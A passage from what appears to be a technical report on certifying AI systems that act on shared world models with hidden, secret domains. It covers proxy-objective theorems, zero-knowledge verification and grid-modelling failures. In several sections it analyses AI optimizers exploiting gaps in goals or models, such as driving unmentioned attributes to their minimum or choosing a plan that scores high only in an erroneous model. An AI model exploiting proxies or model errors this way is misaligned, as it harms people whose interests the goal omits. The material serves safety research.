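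*Distributed Influence-Augmented Local Simulators for Parallel MARL in Large Networked Systems* (Suau, He and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to many agents learning at once (multi-agent reinforcement learning, or MARL) by giving each agent its own small simulator. Training 100 traffic lights took less than six hours, against an estimated ten days or more on the full simulator, a speed-up of about 40 times. The policies were also better, although the full-simulator runs at this size had to stop after a week. With separate simulators, an agent doesn't have to adapt to the others' latest mistakes, as it does when they all learn in one simulator.

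The predictors went out of date as the agents changed. In the traffic task with 25 agents, the researchers had to retrain the predictors at least once every million steps. In the warehouse, training them once at the start was enough. Those predictors were highly inaccurate by the end, yet the robots learned policies as good as the ones learned with more recently trained predictors. An agent's good performance is therefore weak evidence that its model is accurate.

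The first paper describes one way a predictor can fail. In heavy traffic, a new car tends to appear at the edge of the junction three steps after the lights turn green, because the queue moves up. A predictor might therefore learn to expect a car after the lights turn green. That prediction is accurate while the agent performs badly and the roads are jammed, but fails once the agent improves and the queues disappear. Suau and colleagues prevented this error by withholding the state of the lights from the predictor. On a real grid, a predictor trained on the defence site's behaviour before the AI took over might make a similar error, and outsiders would find it hard to know which inputs to remove.

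The researchers trained all these predictors on data from a full simulator, which they also used to test the agents. Only the owner of a hidden domain could supply the training data or the test. Suau and colleagues expect the method to suit water systems, heating, logistics and telecommunications, where regions affect each other through a limited number of variables, but the modeller has to know what those variables are.

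### Attributes that a goal leaves out

The agents in these experiments had no particular reason to look for mistakes in their models, but a planner that picks the best of a great many plans may find them anyway. The closest theory concerns gaps in an agent's goals rather than in its world model.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L attributes. Each has a lowest possible value, and people always prefer more of it. But the attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. An AI receives a *proxy*, a goal that mentions only some of the attributes, and changes the world step by step to score as high on it as possible. By Theorem 1, if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum.

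The proof is by contradiction. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum in the final state, the AI could get a higher score by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to increase a mentioned attribute, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose that no value can fall below zero, that the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and that its goal includes only the first two. The total value to people starts at 16. As the system moves resources to revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four values are 5, so an observer who checked at that point would see an improvement. The goal still rewards further shifts, so the system continues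 until the values are about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. The total is then about 14, less than at the start, although the system's own score has risen from 2 to 14.

The size of the loss depends on how low the unmentioned attributes can go. Theorem 2 gives the condition for unlimited loss. Roughly, the condition is that within the physical constraints, gains in some attributes can never make up for unlimited losses in another.

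### Variables that a world model leaves out

The argument also applies when the AI can take something from the hidden domain without knowing whose it is. If the grid AI's goal includes only exports and it may use any power that civilians don't, it will export all of that power and leave the defence site with none, as Theorem 1 predicts. Also removing the site from the world model doesn't change this result, because the power still looks spare to the AI.

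The argument fails when no visible resource connects the two. Suppose two roads look equally good in the shared model, but a heavy convoy on one of them would damage a base's buried sensors. Unlike in Theorem 1, where the AI gains something by depleting an attribute, here it gains nothing by choosing the road with the sensors, so it damages them only by chance.

Rules that protect the visible world can, however, shift harm to the hidden part. Suppose the safety specification limits the noise from cargo drones over every town in the shared model, and the model shows the land around a secret listening post as empty. No noise limit applies to that land, so the most efficient permitted route may well cross it. The listening post is likely to get more traffic as the parties tighten protections for the places they have declared.

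Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The AI can avoid changing attributes that its goal doesn't mention, or people can keep updating the goal as the world changes. Both are hard to apply to a hidden domain. The AI would need to know about the listening post to leave it undisturbed, and the post's owner would have to complain to get the goal updated.

### Goals that leave nothing out

An objective that mentions everything people value can also fail. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) examine when an AI's values can pass a test of similarity to human values and still lead to disaster. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it ever harder drives the expected value to people to the lowest possible level.

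In one example, a railway junction has two switches and four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains collide. An AI that agrees on the first three but values the collision at 1 will choose the collision, even though it is right about three of the four settings. Cross and colleagues prove that when people consider no outcome perfect, catastrophic proxies can pass the test if it tolerates even one wrong setting. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, so the test would have to rule out an error rate of about one in a million.

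In a continuous world, where outcomes vary smoothly, no tolerance is strict enough, because the AI's values can always have a narrow spike at the worst point that is too thin for the test to catch. A third result concerns proxies that include every attribute but weigh them differently from people. The AI then ends at a point where no attribute can rise without another falling, but of all such points, it may be the one people like least. For example, a restaurant AI that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might serve as many meals as possible and leave every customer dissatisfied.

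The railway result applies almost directly to world models. For each plan π, let f(π) be the value of what would really happen and g(π) the value of what the model predicts. Suppose f and g agree on 999 plans out of 1,000, but g is highest for the remaining plan, which would really be a disaster. Someone who tested one plan at random would find the error one time in a thousand, but a planner that compares all the plans using g will choose the disastrous one every time.

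Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They also say the spike in their proof isn't very natural. This makes accidental spikes less worrying, but in a model shared by rivals, the owner of a hidden domain might put a spike into its coarse-grained entry on purpose.

The paper favours designs that optimise less hard, such as *quantilizers*, which pick at random from the best few per cent of options. Picking from the top tenth of the 1,000 plans would reduce the chance of disaster from certainty to one in 100, which is still far too high for a certificate.

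### Planners and learned world models

AI developers increasingly use world models that a network learns from data instead of models that people write. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey 163 works on these models and their safety. They warn that planners can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, and that a plan with no violations in the model may be unsafe if the model omits the relevant event. For example, a robot might lose track of an obstacle that is out of sight, predict a clear path and drive into it.

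The survey proposes calling an error *decision-critical* if it changes a decision that matters for safety, such as which plan ranks as safest. This is a better measure than average accuracy, since a planner can still avoid an obstacle even if its model gets every cloud wrong. The survey also calls for tests of whether planners seek out the least certain parts of a model. But it reports that few studies trace a wrong prediction through to its consequences, so it is still unclear how often strong planners would exploit a gap as large as a missing military network.

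Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives a hypothetical case similar to a hidden domain. A delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor finds a shortcut that its model predicts to be safe, but forklifts it has never encountered use the same route. Delgrange points out that existing estimates of a model's error often assume that the data stay the same, while an improving agent moves into places where it has little data.

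Delgrange would have the verifier mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has learned more. Another method in the paper, *safe policy improvement*, keeps every world model that fits the data so far and accepts a new policy only if it does better than the current one under all of them. This resembles using a credal set. Classical versions need a lot of data and don't scale to large problems. A robot can gather more data by watching the shortcut for a week, but a state that hides a domain has usually forbidden that kind of observation.

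With a sound over-approximation, searching through more plans can't turn up one that passes the check and then overloads the grid, as long as the range for the site's load is right. An AI trained on the average load might earn excellent returns for months, then overload the grid when demand from the site and the city peaks at the same time.

More testing is of limited help, because it takes many trials to show that a failure is rare. After n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a risk is below one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials, all under the conditions that matter. If a defence site goes on alert one day a year and each alert counts as one trial, that would take 300,000 years. A simulator could produce as many alerts in an afternoon, but only the site's owner could build it.

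## Cryptographic proofs about a domain that stays secret

An owner with a private simulator can check whether a hidden domain meets its contract. The other parties must take the owner's word for the result unless the owner can prove it without showing them the simulator, which a zero-knowledge proof makes possible. Cryptographers invented these proofs in the mid-1980s. According to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* (2026), cryptographers can construct one for any proof that a verifier could check in the open. Proofs about whole systems that stay secret are much more recent.

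### Committing to a secret

The owner begins with a *commitment*, which fixes a secret number without showing it. In Pedersen's scheme, the owner commits to a load of v megawatts by picking a random number r and publishing

c = g^v · w^r,

where g and w are public elements of a mathematical group, usually points on an elliptic curve. The owner can open the commitment later by revealing v and r. Until then c gives nothing away, because every other load v′ has a matching r′ that would have produced the same c.

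To cheat, the owner would have to find one of those matches. If w = g^t, two openings agree only when

v + t·r = v′ + t·r′,

so anyone with a second opening can calculate t = (v − v′) / (r′ − r). This t is the *discrete logarithm* of w, and nobody has published a practical way to find it on a well-chosen curve with an ordinary computer.

### Model checking in zero knowledge

In *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026) use commitments to prove that a secret system meets a public specification on all its runs. ARIA helped to fund the work. A small version of the defence site can illustrate the method. Its load is always a multiple of 10 MW between 0 and 150 MW, which gives 16 possible loads and 256 conceivable steps from one load to the next. Its contract caps the load at 120 MW.

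The owner first commits to the site's possible starting loads and the steps it can take. Software then turns the public specification into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs the specification forbids. It marks some of the automaton's transitions so that the forbidden runs are those that pass through marked transitions infinitely often.

The owner publishes a *ranking function* as the certificate. It assigns a whole number or infinity to each pair of site and automaton states. The value must be finite at the start, never rise, and fall at every marked transition. A whole number can't fall forever, so no run can pass marked transitions infinitely often, which means no run breaks the specification. For a simple cap, the ranking function can be 0 as long as the load has stayed within 120 MW and infinity otherwise. The conditions then require the site to start within the cap and never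 exceed it.

The last task is to tie the public certificate to the secret system. Both sides list every step that would violate the certificate. Here these are the steps from one of the 13 permitted loads to one of the 3 forbidden ones, which makes 39. The owner has encoded the site's steps as a polynomial p, equal to 1 at each real step and 0 at every other. It is zero at all 39 forbidden points, e₁ to e₃₉, exactly when

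p(X) = (X − e₁)(X − e₂) ··· (X − e₃₉) · k(X)

for some polynomial k. The owner proves that k exists without revealing it or p. The proof consists of two group elements however large the system is. The verifier learns that the site can take none of the 39 forbidden steps, but not which of the other 217 it can take.

This fills a gap in assume-guarantee reasoning, where outsiders could check that the contracts fit together but not that a hidden domain stays in its safe states. The ranking function can also be used to prove that something will eventually happen. In one example, a computer asks for a connection, waits for a reply, and tries again with a longer wait. Berrang and colleagues prove that it never waits forever.

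Listing pairs of states soon becomes expensive, so a second version describes the system by rules made of linear inequalities over whole numbers. The owner then has to show that the secret rules and a violation can't both hold. Suppose the site's load comes from a radar and a battery charger:

radar ≤ 70, charger ≤ 40, load ≤ radar + charger, load ≥ 121.

Adding these inequalities gives 121 ≤ 110, which is false. By Farkas' lemma, whenever linear inequalities have no common solution, some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction like this one. The owner keeps the figures 70 and 40 secret and proves in zero knowledge that suitable weights exist.

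One task may need thousands of these contradictions, and the software combines them into one by multiplying each by a different power of a random number. Berrang and colleagues choose the exponents so that no three are evenly spaced. With exponents 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, a dishonest owner could make an error in one contradiction cancel against leftover products of others.

### From prototype to control network

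Within two hours, the version that lists states handled systems of up to about 2^12 (roughly 4,000) states, and the version that uses inequalities reached about 2^21 (roughly 2 million). The largest system, a model of how a computer obtains a network address, had almost two million states. Its proof took 25 minutes to produce and 3 minutes to check on a machine with 32 virtual processors.

For the version with inequalities, the time and memory needed for a proof depend on the number of contradictions and hardly at all on the number of states. Cutting the same model to about 19,000 states left the proving time at 25 minutes. A scheduler that shares a processor among four programs required 13,746 contradictions and took 68 minutes. With five programs, the scheduler had only about 1,200 states but required 38,427 contradictions, and the prover ran out of memory.

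A control network with 100 circuit breakers, each open or closed, has 2^100 states, or about 10^30, before anyone counts loads or voltages. Listing them is hopeless. With inequalities, most of the contradictions come from a term

n · m² · a,

where n is the number of rules, m the number of pieces in the ranking function and a the number of transitions in the automaton. A network with 1,000 rules, 50 pieces and 3 transitions would need 7.5 million, more than 500 times as many as the largest completed run. An owner could reduce this by committing to a coarser private model, provided that it soundly over-approximates the site.

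The method can't handle some contracts at any size. It covers only claims about every run, so it can't express the hospital's claim that operators will always have some way to restore power. It also doesn't provide the probability bounds that the safety specification requires. Berrang and colleagues expect to extend it to probabilistic and physical systems, but continuous quantities such as voltage would require more general cryptographic routines.

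### Secret circuits and secret filters

*Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (Shen, Huang and Jin, 2026) considers a firm selling a chip design to a buyer who fears a hidden backdoor. The firm wants to prove that its secret circuit does exactly what a public specification requires. It combines the circuit and the specification into one circuit that gives both the same input and outputs 1 if their answers differ. It then proves that no input can produce a 1.

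Earlier protocols proved that public formulas were contradictory, and Shen and colleagues noticed that a secret formula makes fraud possible. A dishonest firm could plant a contradiction in its own part, such as a wire being both on and off, which would let it prove any claim. Shen and colleagues therefore require two further proofs: that the secret part is consistent by itself, and that it connects to the public part only at the agreed inputs and outputs.

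The protocol was tested on 37 small circuits. A circuit that adds 4-bit numbers took about 3 seconds. Multiplying 4-bit numbers took 53 seconds, 5-bit numbers 7 minutes and 6-bit numbers 69 minutes. The slowest circuit, an 8-bit multiplier of a kind used in cryptography, took 2 hours and 46 minutes. The S-box, a substitution step in the standard cipher AES, took 83 minutes, or 29 with a shortcut that reveals more of the proof's structure. An S-box has only 256 possible inputs, so anyone with the circuit could try them all. The circuits also have no memory, while almost any system at a naval base has some.

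*Coinductive Proofs of Regular Expression Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* by Kolesar, Ali and colleagues (2025) presents Crêpe, a tool that proves that two secret regular expressions accept exactly the same text. Regular expressions are patterns that software uses to recognise email addresses or suspicious network traffic. Equivalent patterns can differ greatly in speed, and a slow one took the internet company Cloudflare offline worldwide for 27 minutes in 2019. Crêpe checked 84 per cent of its proofs within 15 seconds on patterns of 2 to 60 characters. The stricter secrecy settings made the median run 35 per cent slower.

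Crêpe suggests a way to handle updates. If inspectors have already accepted a military network's traffic filter, its owner could replace the filter and prove that the new one lets through the same traffic, without showing either version to anyone else.

### What certificates and verdicts reveal

A zero-knowledge proof hides the system, but the specification and certificate are public. Berrang and colleagues warn that these could, in the extreme case, determine the secret system completely, and they leave open how to choose safe ones. In their connection example, anyone who reads the ranking function can see that the computer makes at most three attempts and how long its timer can run. The variables that describe the system are also public, so the method cannot hide that a domain exists.

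The defence site could have the same problem. If it stays below 120 MW only because the radar and the charger never run together, the ranking function has to treat that combination as forbidden, and a rival can learn this rule from the certificate. If a circuit breaker enforces the cap, the certificate doesn't need to include the rule.

Verdicts leak even when certificates don't. On the grid with the secret load, suppose a rival knows only that the site's peak, H, is a whole number of megawatts between 0 and 300. An export of x is safe exactly when

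x ≤ 200 − H,

counting imports as negative exports. By asking whether 50 MW is safe, the rival learns whether H is at most 150. Each answer halves the remaining range, and since 301 possibilities are fewer than 2^9, nine answers always suffice. For the true peak of 150 MW, eight are enough. The rival asks about exports of 50, 125, 88, 69, 59, 54, 52 and 51 MW, and hears yes to the first and no to all the others.

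Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof of each of those verdicts would not stop the leak, because the information is in the statements that the owner proves. An AI that isn't trying to spy could submit much the same queries while looking for the largest export that the verifier will approve. When it settles on 50 MW, anyone who knows the other figures can work out the peak.

The owner can limit what rivals learn by agreeing on one question in advance and refusing the rest, or by answering only in steps of 50 MW. With those steps, rivals would see a ceiling of 150 MW whether the true peak was 101 or 150, but the owner would give up as much as 49 MW in exports. A new proof after each refit would still reveal when the site had moved to a different step.

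Google faced a related problem in March 2026, when it gave a zero-knowledge proof that it had a quantum circuit for breaking elliptic-curve encryption. It kept the circuit secret to prevent misuse but disclosed that it used 1,175 logical qubits (the error-corrected units of a quantum computer) and more than two million Toffoli gates, a type of basic operation. Bischoff reports that the secret lasted only a few days. *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that outsiders had reproduced the circuits and improved on them by June. Knowing that a circuit of that size existed probably helped them.

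### The committed model and the real site

The proofs apply only to the committed model, which may differ greatly from the real site. Berrang and colleagues' conditions allow even a model with no steps. Its polynomial is zero everywhere, so its owner could give a valid proof of any cap, because a site that does nothing can't exceed one. A consistency check like the one for circuits would catch some empty models, but it wouldn't catch false models that are consistent.

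In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson raises this objection about machines that people can see, asking how anyone could know that "the machine described by the proof is this machine", with the same transistors and wires and no secret backdoors. When the domain is hidden, the other parties can't look at the machine at all.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* says that cryptographic authentication can link a certificate to a particular system, using special hardware such as flexHEG, a proposed mechanism for governing AI chips. In a typical design, a chip computes a fingerprint of the software it is running and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip. The other parties compare this fingerprint with the one in the certificate. Ammann concedes that they must also be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

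This reply is fairly convincing for a firewall or a pump controller, where the promise is mostly about software, but weaker for a promise about a whole site. A chip can be used to verify the program that runs the battery charger, but not to rule out a second power cable. Rival states would also have to agree on who makes the chip. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* that trusted hardware needs little computation but depends on trust in its vendor, whereas zero-knowledge proofs need more and depend on cryptographic assumptions. A certificate for a real installation would need both methods.

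Another critic, Hatfield-Dodds, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proofs relative to a world model only move the problem, since someone still has to show that the model matches the world. For a hidden domain, moving the problem can help. The owner can't change a model after committing to it, so one inspection that compares the model with the site can support many later proofs, at least until the site changes.

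The inspection need not expose everything, because in Berrang and colleagues' version with inequalities, the owner can open one column of a committed table and keep the others closed. Inspectors could pick columns at random and compare them with the equipment. Twenty checks would have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one false column if a tenth of the columns were false, but only a 2 per cent chance if one in 1,000 were. This test would not detect equipment missing from the model, so inspectors would also have to choose objects on the site and ask where they appear in the model.

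The parties could instead apply the cryptography to measurements. A sealed meter on the site's cable might commit to each reading, and the owner could prove that every reading lay between 0 and 120 MW without revealing any of them. Multiplying Pedersen commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the readings, so the owner could also prove a monthly total. These proofs concern the real cable, much as zero-knowledge checks on warheads concern real objects. They show only that the site kept its promise last month, and the parties have to trust the meter.

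### What the secrecy and soundness depend on

The protocols rest on different assumptions, and the assumptions that keep a secret are often not the ones that stop an owner from cheating.

| Protocol | What keeps the domain secret | What stops a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| Berrang and colleagues, listed states | Random masking of the committed polynomials | An honest setup and a relative of the discrete-logarithm problem |
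| Berrang and colleagues, inequalities | Pedersen commitments, and a hash function that behaves like a random one | Discrete logarithms, the same hash function and an honest setup |
| Shen and colleagues, circuits | Random keys and a keyed hash function | A secret number held by the verifier |

The setup for listed states produces public values from a secret number, and anyone who kept that number could forge proofs. Several parties can generate the values together, so that the secret is safe as long as at least one of them destroys its share. Rival countries could all take part, and each would then need to trust only itself.

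Shen and colleagues' protocol works differently. For each secret value u, the owner holds a tag and the verifier holds a key, with

tag = key + u · Δ,

where Δ is a secret 128-bit number that only the verifier knows. To claim u′ in place of u, the owner would have to change the tag by (u′ − u) · Δ, which means guessing Δ. But a verifier who knows Δ could make up a convincing record alone, so a record of the session proves nothing to a third party. Each party to a shared model would have to run the protocol with the owner itself, whereas Berrang and colleagues' proofs can be checked by anyone.

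A large quantum computer could forge Berrang and colleagues' proofs by calculating discrete logarithms, but it could not recover a load from an old Pedersen commitment, because every load fits the commitment equally well. According to Bischoff, the record in July 2026 was just under 100 logical qubits, far fewer than the 1,175 in Google's circuit, but Google thinks quantum computers could break common encryption by the end of the decade. Agreements meant to last beyond then would need different protocols.

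AI has also begun to find weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack by its model Claude Mythos Preview on HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that the attack cut the work of recovering a key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38 for the smallest test version. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published its findings. Anthropic also found a better attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds than the standard.

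Neither result breaks the protocols described here. HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, rather than on discrete logarithms, and Anthropic says that neither attack affects systems in use. Birch concludes that AI has made some progress, "but not yet where it matters most". But HAWK had survived two years of expert review, so surviving such review is now weaker evidence of safety, especially for the newer schemes that might replace elliptic curves. A state that discovered a fast way to compute discrete logarithms would have a strong reason to keep it secret, since its forged proofs would look exactly like genuine ones.

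Programming errors have so far been the more immediate danger. The security firm Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's code to produce a proof of a better circuit that didn't exist, as described in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). Bischoff adds that the flawed system could certify a circuit with no Toffoli gates, which could not have computed anything. Google repaired the code, and its scientific claims remained valid.

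AI can help find such errors before a rival does. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) describe a bug their AI auditor found in a library for OpenVM, a system that proves in zero knowledge that a program ran correctly. The bug, which the developers have fixed, let a dishonest prover forge one of the basic equations that such proofs rely on. Mistakes in the mathematical arguments behind a protocol are harder to catch automatically because they don't cause crashes. *Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?* (2026) introduces an auditing system that instead learns from experts' rulings on disputed cases.

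## What power grids and other infrastructure show about hidden components

A zero-knowledge proof can't correct an owner's mistakes about its own site. Power companies have long faced this problem because they plan with models in which parts of the system are missing, simplified or sealed. The owners of those parts were mostly cooperative or regulated, and their errors were mostly honest. Rivals who negotiated a shared model would have to expect deliberate errors as well as honest ones.

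### Power cuts that reached the gas supply

In February 2021, extreme cold hit Texas and the states around it. It affected 1,045 generating units, according to *Making the Grid More Climate-Resilient* (2021), a summary of the official inquiry by the law firm Mayer Brown. The grid that ERCOT operates for most of Texas lost an average of 34,000 MW of generation for more than two days. That was nearly half of the year's record winter demand of 69,871 MW, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a presentation by FERC, the US federal energy regulator. Grid operators kept the rest of the system running by cutting off 23,418 MW of customer demand, the largest such event in US history.

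Some of those customers were gas producers. Without electricity, their pumps and processing plants stopped, so less gas reached the power stations. Stations that ran short of gas generated less electricity, which worsened the power shortage. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) reported that most of the surveyed gas facilities had not been identified as critical or otherwise protected from the cuts.

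The loop made the crisis worse but did not start it. By 14 February, the day before ERCOT's power cuts began, 60 per cent of the gas-fired units with fuel problems had failed, failed to start or reduced their output. Ice had also brought down power lines to the gas fields.

The plans for rationing electricity treated a gas compressor as a customer that only used power. A world model built on those plans would have allowed the compressor's power to be cut, because it would have omitted how the cut would affect the electricity supply through the gas network. Nobody had hidden this connection on purpose. JD Supra's *FERC and NERC take action on winter* reports that the inquiry found the grid operators communicated well with each other. However, they largely lacked a list of the circuits that supplied the gas industry. By April 2022, Texas had adopted a map of the gas and electric facilities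 that depend on each other, according to FERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2022).

A state would be very unlikely to give a rival such a map, because it is also a list of targets. It could instead name the circuits that must stay on, without giving reasons, and add some ordinary ones as decoys. Other customers would then be without power for longer. Suppose a town has 100 equal circuits and has to keep 20 off at any time. If all of them take turns, each is off for just under five hours a day. If 40 are exempt, the other 60 are each off for eight hours. The owner would also have to know which circuits matter to it, and most of the surveyed gas facilities in Texas were missing from the protected list even though they had no need for secrecy.

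### Gradual loss and sudden collapse

Leaving out a link between two networks can also hide how suddenly they fail. Buldyrev, Parshani and Paul (2009) analysed this mathematically in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, and *Nature* published the work in 2010. A later paper with the same title (2010) gives an example in which power stations and computer servers depend on each other, and the failure of a single station leads to a blackout of more than half the system.

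In the simplest version, every node in one network has a partner in the other. A node works only if it is linked to the main cluster of its own network and its partner works. When some nodes fail, their partners fail too. This cuts more nodes off from the main cluster, so their partners also fail, and failures spread back and forth between the networks until they stop or no working nodes are left.

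Suppose both networks are random, with an average of k links per node, and a share p of the nodes survives the initial damage. The share S that still works at the end satisfies

S = p(1 − e^(−kS)) for one network alone, and

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))² for a coupled pair.

The term in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the working cluster. It is squared for the pair because the node's partner must have such a link too. With four links per node, the equations give the following results.

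| Nodes lost at the start | Still working, one network alone | Still working, coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | none |

In a single network of this kind, the main cluster shrinks gradually as nodes are removed and disappears only when 75 per cent of them are gone. In the coupled pair, the main cluster drops from 37 per cent of the nodes to nothing when the initial damage rises by one percentage point. Even with no initial damage, a coupled pair has a main cluster only if its nodes average at least about 2.45 links, compared with just over 1 for a single network.

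A modeller who could see only one of the two networks might test the model against small failures. If a fifth of the nodes failed, the model would predict that 76 per cent still worked, when the real figure would be 71. The modeller could easily put that difference down to noise, and it gives little warning that the networks collapse when 39 per cent of nodes fail. The modeller might also recommend the wrong improvements. Buldyrev and colleagues found that a wide spread in the number of links per node, with a few very well-connected nodes, makes a single network more robust to random failures but coupled networks more fragile.

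These thresholds don't carry over directly to real infrastructure. A substation can keep running after it loses its connection to the main cluster, and batteries can cover a short outage. If only a few nodes depend on the other network, the loss becomes gradual again. The owner of a hidden network could therefore help the verifier by stating what share of the visible nodes depends on hidden ones, and what share of the hidden nodes depends on visible ones, without naming any.

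### A small circuit in place of a neighbour's grid

Grid operators usually replace a neighbouring grid in their models with a small circuit that behaves the same way at the border, rather than leaving the grid out. The classic method is *Ward reduction*, which the engineer J. B. Ward published in 1949.

Suppose a visible grid touches its neighbour at two substations, A and B. Inside the neighbour's territory, both have lines to a hidden substation, C, which draws a current of 90 units. The line from A to C has a conductance of 3 (a measure of how easily current flows through it), and the line from B to C has a conductance of 6. If V_A and V_B are the voltages at A and B, the currents that flow into the neighbour's grid are

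from A: 2 × (V_A − V_B) + 30

from B: 2 × (V_B − V_A) + 60.

The modeller can therefore delete C, draw a single line of conductance 2 between A and B, and add a load of 30 at A and 60 at B. Nobody measuring at A and B could tell the difference. For a grid of any size, the formula for the new lines is

Y_eq = Y_bb − Y_be · Y_ee⁻¹ · Y_eb,

where the matrices Y hold the conductances, b stands for the border substations and e for the neighbour's interior.

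This is a very good form of coarse-graining for secrecy, because many different interiors produce the figures 2, 30 and 60, including one without C. The small circuit is also exact, as long as the neighbour's grid is linear and nothing inside it changes.

If a breaker opens the line from B to C, however, the line between A and B should vanish from the small circuit, and the load at A should jump from 30 to 90. An AI policy certified on the assumption that the load at A is at most 50 could then overload the substation. The method also treats the hidden loads and generators as fixed, whereas real generators adjust to hold up the voltage. Engineers often add an imaginary generator at the border to imitate this adjustment, but the circuit still represents a grid that has settled and captures little of the first seconds after a fault.

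An owner can account for the breakers by publishing a separate small circuit for each arrangement: both lines in service, only A's, or only B's. The verifier must then prove that a policy is safe for all three. If the owner instead gives separate ranges for A and B, the verifier must reserve 90 at each, even though the total never exceeds 90.

Friendly operators can send each other a new circuit whenever a line goes out of service. A state that did the same for a grid serving its military bases would reveal to a rival when the bases' power supply was weakest. The rival could check the published circuit against meter readings at A and B, but only for conditions that had already occurred.

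### Sealed models of inverters

Solar farms, batteries and many wind farms connect to the grid through *inverters*, electronic devices whose response to a disturbance depends largely on software. Manufacturers treat the software as a trade secret and often give grid planners a compiled model, which the planners can run but not read. Planners also use standard models from public libraries, with known equations and adjustable settings.

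The models have a poor record. NERC (2025), which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, analysed ten disturbances since 2016 in which such plants unexpectedly reduced their output, by nearly 15,000 MW in total. About two-thirds of this loss occurred from 2020 to 2024. NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry* (2025) reports that planners had not predicted the major events and that NERC's own studies could not reproduce them afterwards.

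NERC then asked owners which settings their plants used and compared the answers with the models for 150 plants. The figures below are the shares of plants whose models matched the owners' answers.

| Setting | Owner's own model file | Model of the whole interconnected grid |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to changes in frequency | 87% | 87% |
| How strongly it responds to high frequency | 40% | 30% |
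| The low voltage at which it enters emergency mode | 38% | 27% |
| The high voltage at which it enters emergency mode | 52% | 37% |

These percentages describe individual settings, and a small difference in a setting may not matter, so they don't mean that 73 per cent of plants would behave wrongly when the voltage fell. But planners could read these settings in the model files, so trade secrecy can't explain the mismatches. Many owners didn't have the information readily available, and some relied entirely on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the form. NERC also asked owners to make sure that software updates didn't reset their equipment to factory values without their noticing.

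In a shared world model, a contract might also fail because its owner made the promise sincerely but didn't understand the equipment.

NERC's May 2025 alert required companies to reply but did not penalise them for ignoring its advice. *Inadequate Inverter Performance and Modeling*, from the regional reliability organisation MRO, describes stricter standards that are following. Some make owners analyse unexpected losses of output, and another, on checking models against equipment, passed its final ballot in October 2025. Rival states have no regulator above them that could impose such rules.

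### Testing a sealed device from outside

Engineers can learn a good deal about a sealed inverter from its terminals. In an *impedance scan*, they add a small ripple of a single frequency to the voltage and measure the ripple that appears in the current. They then repeat this at many other frequencies. Dividing the current ripple by the voltage ripple gives the device's *admittance*, Y. If the grid's impedance at the same point is Z, a ripple that travels once round the loop between grid and device returns multiplied by Z · Y. Provided that each side is stable by itself, the connection is stable if

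|Z(f) · Y(f)| < 1 at every frequency f.

This is the same condition that made disturbances die away between two contracts. It is stricter than necessary, and engineers have a more precise test, the Nyquist criterion, which also accounts for the ripple's timing. For three-phase equipment, a small matrix of admittances replaces each single number.

Suppose the scan finds that Y never exceeds 0.1 per ohm. On a strong grid with an impedance of at most 2 ohms, the product is at most 0.2, and the engineers can approve the connection. On a weak grid where the impedance reaches 12 ohms, the product can be 1.2, and the test is inconclusive. An approval may not last, because a grid can change from strong to weak when a single line goes out of service.

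*Passivity* removes this dependence on the rest of the grid. A device is passive if it can never feed net energy into a ripple, which for a single admittance means that

Re Y(f) ≥ 0 at every frequency f.

If every device is passive, any network built from them is also passive, and the ordinary losses in the lines then damp the ripples. Passivity is close to an ideal contract for a hidden domain because each owner could have its own device tested separately, and nobody would need to know what else was on the grid.

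Few inverters are passive at every frequency. A charger that always draws 1,000 watts, for example, takes 10 amps at 100 volts but only 9.9 amps at 101 volts. Its current falls when the voltage rises, so it can amplify slow ripples. Engineers can redesign the controls to make the device passive over the frequencies that matter most, and rely on scans for the rest.

Both tests use small ripples around one operating condition, so a scan at noon may not describe the inverter at dusk. A scan that changes the voltage by 1 per cent will not detect a relay that disconnects the plant when the voltage is 10 per cent too high. If engineers scan the manufacturer's model instead of the machine, the results describe only the model.

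### Voltages behind the boundary

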